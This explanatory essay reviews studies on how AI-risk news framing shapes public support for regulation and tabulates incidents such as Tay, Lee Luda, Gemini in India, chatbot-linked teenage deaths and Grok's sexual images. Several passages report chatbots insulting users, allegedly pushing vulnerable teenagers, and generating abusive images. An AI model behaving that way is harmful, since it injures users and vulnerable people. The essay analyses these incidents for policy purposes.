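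The study by Bingaman and colleagues offers little evidence about support for safety rules. They asked about developing AI, funding it and banning it altogether, but a person can support both more research and stricter testing. The Charles Koch Foundation, whose founder is a prominent opponent of government regulation, paid for the work, though the researchers take sole responsibility for it.

A single sentence is also a poor substitute for a news story. In May 2024, other researchers gave Americans a mock news article of about 400 words on either the benefits or the risks of AI, while a comparison group read only a definition. The article on risks lowered people's expectations of AI's effects on jobs, health care and daily life by 0.80 points on a seven-point scale. It also made them rate federal regulation 0.21 points more important. The article on benefits raised expectations by 0.40 points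 but did not reduce support for regulation.

The frightening article changed what people thought of AI far more than what they wanted the government to do about it. Its estimated effect on support for regulation, 0.21, may also be slightly off. The researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but this rule couldn't apply to the comparison group, which had no article. That group ended up with 1,330 people, and the two article groups with 829 and 877. If impatient readers care less about regulation, removing them only from the article groups would make the frightening article look more effective than it was, and could hide a drop in support after the cheerful one.

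Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, did find such a drop. In their preregistered experiment with 2,142 Americans, positive messages about AI's environmental effects lowered support for regulation and negative messages raised it. Whether a scientist or a journalist delivered the message made little difference. The experiment was not about chatbots, but the agreement on negative messages suggests that alarm raises support for rules, at least for a few minutes.

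#### Fear and hope

In *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk*, Johanna, an Oxford master's student, tested whether emotional tone matters by dividing 1,200 Americans into four groups. One group read nothing, and the other three each read a version of an article saying that powerful AI could cause a global catastrophe. The fear version described only the dangers, the hope version stressed efforts to reduce them, and the mixed version moved from fear to hope.

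Fear raised both perceived risk and support for a six-month pause in AI development the most. In the fear group, 9% of people gave the danger of human extinction the highest possible rating, compared with 2% in the group with no article.

Support for a federal agency that would regulate AI, as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, rose after all three articles. It was highest after the hopeful one, but the differences between the articles were not statistically significant, so the study doesn't establish that hope works better than fear. An automatic summary on the forum where Johanna published the results nevertheless reported that hope creates greater support for regulation. The study does suggest that hope might work by persuading people that regulation would be effective. People who believed this were more likely to support regulation, and the hopeful article, which readers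 also found more credible, gave them more reason to believe it.

Johanna tested many outcomes with one article per tone and asks readers to interpret the results cautiously. Lightspeed Grants funded the study. It supports work on humanity's long-term survival, so it has an interest in knowing how to persuade people of the risks to that survival.

#### One victim or many

*If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, a study led by Tabi Ward, gave 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia a short story about an AI risk, such as a harmful chatbot or a biased facial recognition system. Each story either described a single victim or gave statistics on the scale of the problem. Every story raised concern, but those with a victim raised it significantly more. Participants also rated those stories as more vivid, and the difference in vividness statistically accounted for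 the difference in concern.

This is good evidence for the second and third steps of the argument that alarm helps. It also explains the danger, because readers were more concerned when a story was more vivid, whether or not the harm was common. The most compelling story, about the victim of a nerve agent designed with AI, was the only one that had not come from a news report.

### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

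Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the objection raised by Nature's editors. In three preregistered experiments between February and June 2024, a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain saw either five headlines with their opening sentences or no headlines. The headlines were about AI causing a catastrophe, present harms such as bias and misinformation, or benefits. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that differences in style would not affect the answers.

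Headlines about catastrophe made people rate AI as more capable of causing one, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Concern about present harms also rose in the first experiment, by 0.18 points, contrary to the objection that such headlines reduce it.

In the second experiment, however, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That result just missed statistical significance after a correction for the large number of hypotheses (p = 0.051). Hoes and Gilardi repeated the question with 4,800 new people and found a rise of 0.11, which could easily be due to chance. In the third experiment, participants in every group thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than a catastrophe.

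This is strong evidence against the idea that one kind of worry pushes out another in a person's mind. But front-page space and parliamentary time are limited, so editors and lawmakers could still neglect present harms even if voters care about them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) lists funding, expertise and regulators' attention as questions the experiments leave open. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) also gives reasons to doubt the wider argument. The release of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment in AI and the talk of extinction than some critics' claim that such talk increases hype and investment.

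### Which dangers mobilise people

Trippenbach and colleagues wanted to know which messages would make people sign a petition or contact a representative. On 20 and 21 October 2025 they tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, three each about jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and human extinction. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. A message scored well if people picked it as the most compelling more often than as the least.

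Messages about jobs ranked first, and those about children also ranked high. Messages about extinction ranked last overall, and last or second-last in most age and political groups. The messages about children were the most consistent, and people in focus groups kept bringing up Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, two teenagers whose parents had sued chatbot companies.

The study ranked messages against one another and had no comparison group that read nothing, so even the top-ranked message might have had no effect on anyone. The researchers also did not count how many petitions people signed. In their focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw them as a political issue, and they thought retraining was their own responsibility.

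The researchers also point to internet searches. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, then rose when the Raine family's lawsuit and other suicide stories were in the news. Famous warnings of extinction in 2023 had produced no such rise. The 2025 increase is the most direct sign that reporting on a chatbot incident made people think about regulation, and it counts against the idea that the public had grown tired of the subject. But people may search for "AI regulation" without supporting it, for example for a school assignment, and the increase does not show how many were still interested a month later.

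### Perceived risk, trust and bans

Experiments measure the effect of one text, while surveys can show which beliefs go together in the population. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) used answers from 1,099 American adults, collected between May and July 2023, to measure support for slowing AI development and for banning some advanced AI, such as systems smarter than humans. The table gives the expected difference in support, in standard deviations, between two people who differ by one standard deviation on the belief in the left column and are alike on the others.

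| Belief | Support for slowing AI | Support for bans |
|---|---|---|
| AI is dangerous | +0.49 | +0.59 |
| Trust in government to regulate | +0.16 | +0.12 |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.14 | +0.05 (not significant) |
| Trust in AI systems | −0.18 | −0.16 |

Perceived danger matters most by far, as the fourth step of the argument for alarm requires. If a story raised perceived danger by a fifth of a standard deviation, and if perceived danger really causes the support, then support for slowing AI would rise by roughly 0.2 × 0.49 ≈ 0.1 standard deviations. That is about 0.15 points on the seven-point scale, where one standard deviation was 1.56 points.

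The survey cannot establish the cause, though. People who dislike new technology may both see more danger in AI and want to slow it down, whatever they have read. The relation in the table between trust in government and support for slowing AI also appears only when the researchers compare people with similar trust in companies and in AI. Without that adjustment, the correlation was close to zero (−0.05).

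If those relations are causal, it matters whom a story blames. A story about a negligent company could raise support for rules by lowering trust in the company. A story in which officials also failed, like the later reporting on the Medicare breach in Australia, might offset some of that increase by convincing readers that the government is not competent to regulate.

A Swiss survey run in 2022 and repeated in 2023 found that acceptance of AI had fallen and demand for human control had risen. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) suggests that news about false answers and bias contributed, and that differences in reporting may help explain why opinion moved differently in Switzerland's language regions. The change in opinion is a solid finding, but the role of the news is only a reasonable guess because the researchers did not analyse the reporting.

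### Polls and message tests from 2026

Americans already seem to want stricter rules. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports an early April survey of 2,702 registered voters, in which a majority preferred stricter regulation even if it might make the United States lose its lead over China. Swartz works for the polling firm Change Research, which uses the article to advertise access to its data and names no outside sponsor.

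The firm had found a similar majority in March 2025, with a slightly different question. The Raine lawsuit and the scandal over Grok's sexual images came later, so they cannot have created that majority. They may have made people hold the view more strongly, but a question with two options would not show that.

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes how people responded when a script cited an incident instead of AI executives. Engagious, an American research firm, showed scripts to groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who turned a dial as they approved or disapproved. In late July, the script supported its warnings of catastrophe by citing Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August, the firm replaced the executives with an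 account of the Hugging Face incident. Most participants had not heard of it, many were horrified, and participants no longer dismissed future dangers as fearmongering.

That fits the argument for alarm well, and it suggests that earlier warnings had not stopped people from responding to later ones. But the evidence is weak, because Engagious doesn't say how many people took part and changed other parts of the script between rounds, including replacing an argument that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is dehumanising. It also doesn't name its client, who may well want safety rules, given its main conclusion that a "compelling narrative in support of safety guardrails" exists.

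Participants in the July groups supported all six proposed rules, including government testing of AI systems and a duty to report incidents, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. They apparently did not need to fear a catastrophe to support specific measures, although fear may affect how urgently people want them.

### Reported causes and the rules that followed

Experiments can't show whether lawmakers respond to alarm with a good rule. Six well-known incidents offer a rough check of that last step.

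| Incident | Cause stressed in the news | Cause found by investigators | Rule or order that followed | Did it address the cause? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay, 2016 | Twitter users and their organised attack | No official inquiry; Microsoft admitted an oversight | None | No rule |
| Lee Luda, 2021 | Hate speech and harassment, then misuse of private messages | Scatter Lab had trained it on messages without valid consent | Penalty under existing law; in 2026, an amendment on reusing data | The penalty did; the amendment permits some reuse, with approval |
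| Italian ban on ChatGPT, 2023 | OpenAI's handling of personal data | No legal basis for training, poor information and no age checks, in a decision that a court annulled over jurisdiction | Temporary ban, lifted on conditions | Partly: the conditions covered information and age |
| Gemini in India, 2024 | Google's foreign bias | None before the rule | Permission for "unreliable" models, withdrawn after two weeks | No |
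| Teenagers' deaths, 2024–2025 | A chatbot that "coached" or "pushed" a child, and its maker | No ruling on fault | California's SB 243 | Partly |
| Grok's sexual images, 2026 | Failed safeguards, a supposed apology, then X and xAI | British and EU inquiries still open | EU ban on AI systems that make such images | Largely |

Luda is the only case with an official finding of cause that still stands. In most of the others, lawmakers or ministers acted before anyone had established what went wrong, so the last column relies on judgement.

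The Gemini case is the clearest example of a rule that did not address the problem, because a permit would not have changed what Gemini had learned from articles about Narendra Modi. Newspapers and Google both contributed to this mistake, since the ministry's demand echoed Google's defence that Gemini was not always reliable.

The Luda case went better, although many of the first headlines were about harassment and hate speech. The regulator had a privacy law to enforce, so it punished the misuse of data, but Luda's insults led to no new rules.

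California's SB 243 fits the reported harm better than the alleged fault. It requires referrals to crisis services, but OpenAI says ChatGPT had repeatedly told Adam Raine to seek help. His parents' complaint is that the company let the conversations continue. AB 316, which bars defendants from blaming an AI's autonomy in court, comes closer to addressing that complaint.

Inaccurate reporting did not always lead to bad regulation. Many headlines in January 2026 credited Grok with an apology that nobody at xAI had made, yet the EU's ban targets the systems rather than how they talk to users. Lawmakers had direct evidence in the images Grok had generated. But X had never assessed Grok in its yearly risk reports, a failure that neither the apology stories nor the ban addressed.

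#### Lawmakers' other reasons

None of these rules came from coverage alone. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in 2021, well before ChatGPT. India's minister threatened Google months before a general election. In California, Sewell Setzer's mother had campaigned for SB 243, so legislators heard from her as well as from the newspapers.

Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, tested whether members of the US Congress follow the public's attention to AI. He compared 4.9 million tweets about AI by members of the public between 2017 and 2019 with 1,477 by members of Congress and 5,773 articles in The New York Times. When the public tweeted more about AI, Congress tended to do so afterwards, and news coverage was a weaker predictor. But this held only for AI in general and for its economic side. Public discussion of ethical problems such as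 bias did not predict what Congress tweeted about. The study predates ChatGPT and measures tweets, not laws, and the public's tweets could predict those of Congress without causing them. Still, it gives reason not to assume that public outrage over a chatbot leads to legislation.

Specialists in AI governance give several reasons why some incidents lead to regulation. *AI risks are here* (Bracy, 2026) describes a panel in Dublin introduced by Simon MacDougall of ZoomInfo. He said it was "not always the biggest event that drives new regulation", and that timing, public pressure and the media's reaction also played a part. Gill Whitehead, a visiting fellow at Oxford University who spoke on the panel, expected incidents that harm children to lead to more rules because society tolerates so little risk to them. That would help explain why two lawsuits over teenagers produced a statute in California,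 even though far more people use chatbots for work than confide in them.

### What reporters can do

Much of the research above is useful to campaigners, who want to know which stories increase support for regulation. A reporter who chose stories to increase that support would also be campaigning. Reporters can do more good by giving readers what they need to judge whether a proposed rule fits the failure. No experiment has tested all of the following advice together, but some evidence supports each part.

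Reporters should name the company and say what it decided. In survey experiments with 7,867 Americans, conducted in 2022 and 2023, FrameWorks Institute found that explaining the part people play in building AI weakened the belief that AI doesn't need humans to function. The institute writes for advocates, but the finding is useful whatever one thinks of their aims. Its *Communicating About the Social Implications of AI* (2021) records that it carried out an earlier stage of the work with the MacArthur Foundation's programme on technology in the public interest. Readers can't tell from a headline like "Chatbot insults minister" whom a rule should bind. If users provoked the chatbot, reporters should say so and ask what the company had done to prepare for it. Naming the company may also keep distrust from spreading to chatbots that don't share the fault.

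Reporters should also say how common the failure is. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that a list of incidents cannot show this without figures on use and reporting. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice in one of every 100,000 conversations and holds ten million conversations a day, it gives dangerous advice 100 times a day. A headline with either number alone would mislead, since the first sounds negligible and the second sounds like an epidemic. The company usually has both figures, so reporters should ask for them and report any refusal. A rare failure may still justify a rule, as with aircraft, but readers should know whether the failure is rare.

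Reporting how often such incidents happen matters most in stories about a single victim, because those stories raise the most concern. Leaving the victim out would be a poor solution, as it was when most coverage of Tay ignored the people the chatbot had insulted. Adding a sentence on frequency to the personal story has little downside.

Reporters most often leave out whether and how the company fixed the problem. They should find out what the company changed, try the same prompt again, and return to the story when a regulator or court decides. Vice's test of the Chai app after the death in Belgium was more useful to a lawmaker than another account of the chatbot's jealousy. Readers who saw the news of Italy's fine against OpenAI also needed to learn that it was annulled 16 months later.

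Reporting on fixes may also affect support for regulation. In Johanna's experiment, people who expected regulation to work were more willing to support it. Readers who hear only about failures can't know when a rule has fixed something. They also need to know when a rule has failed, before their representatives copy it.
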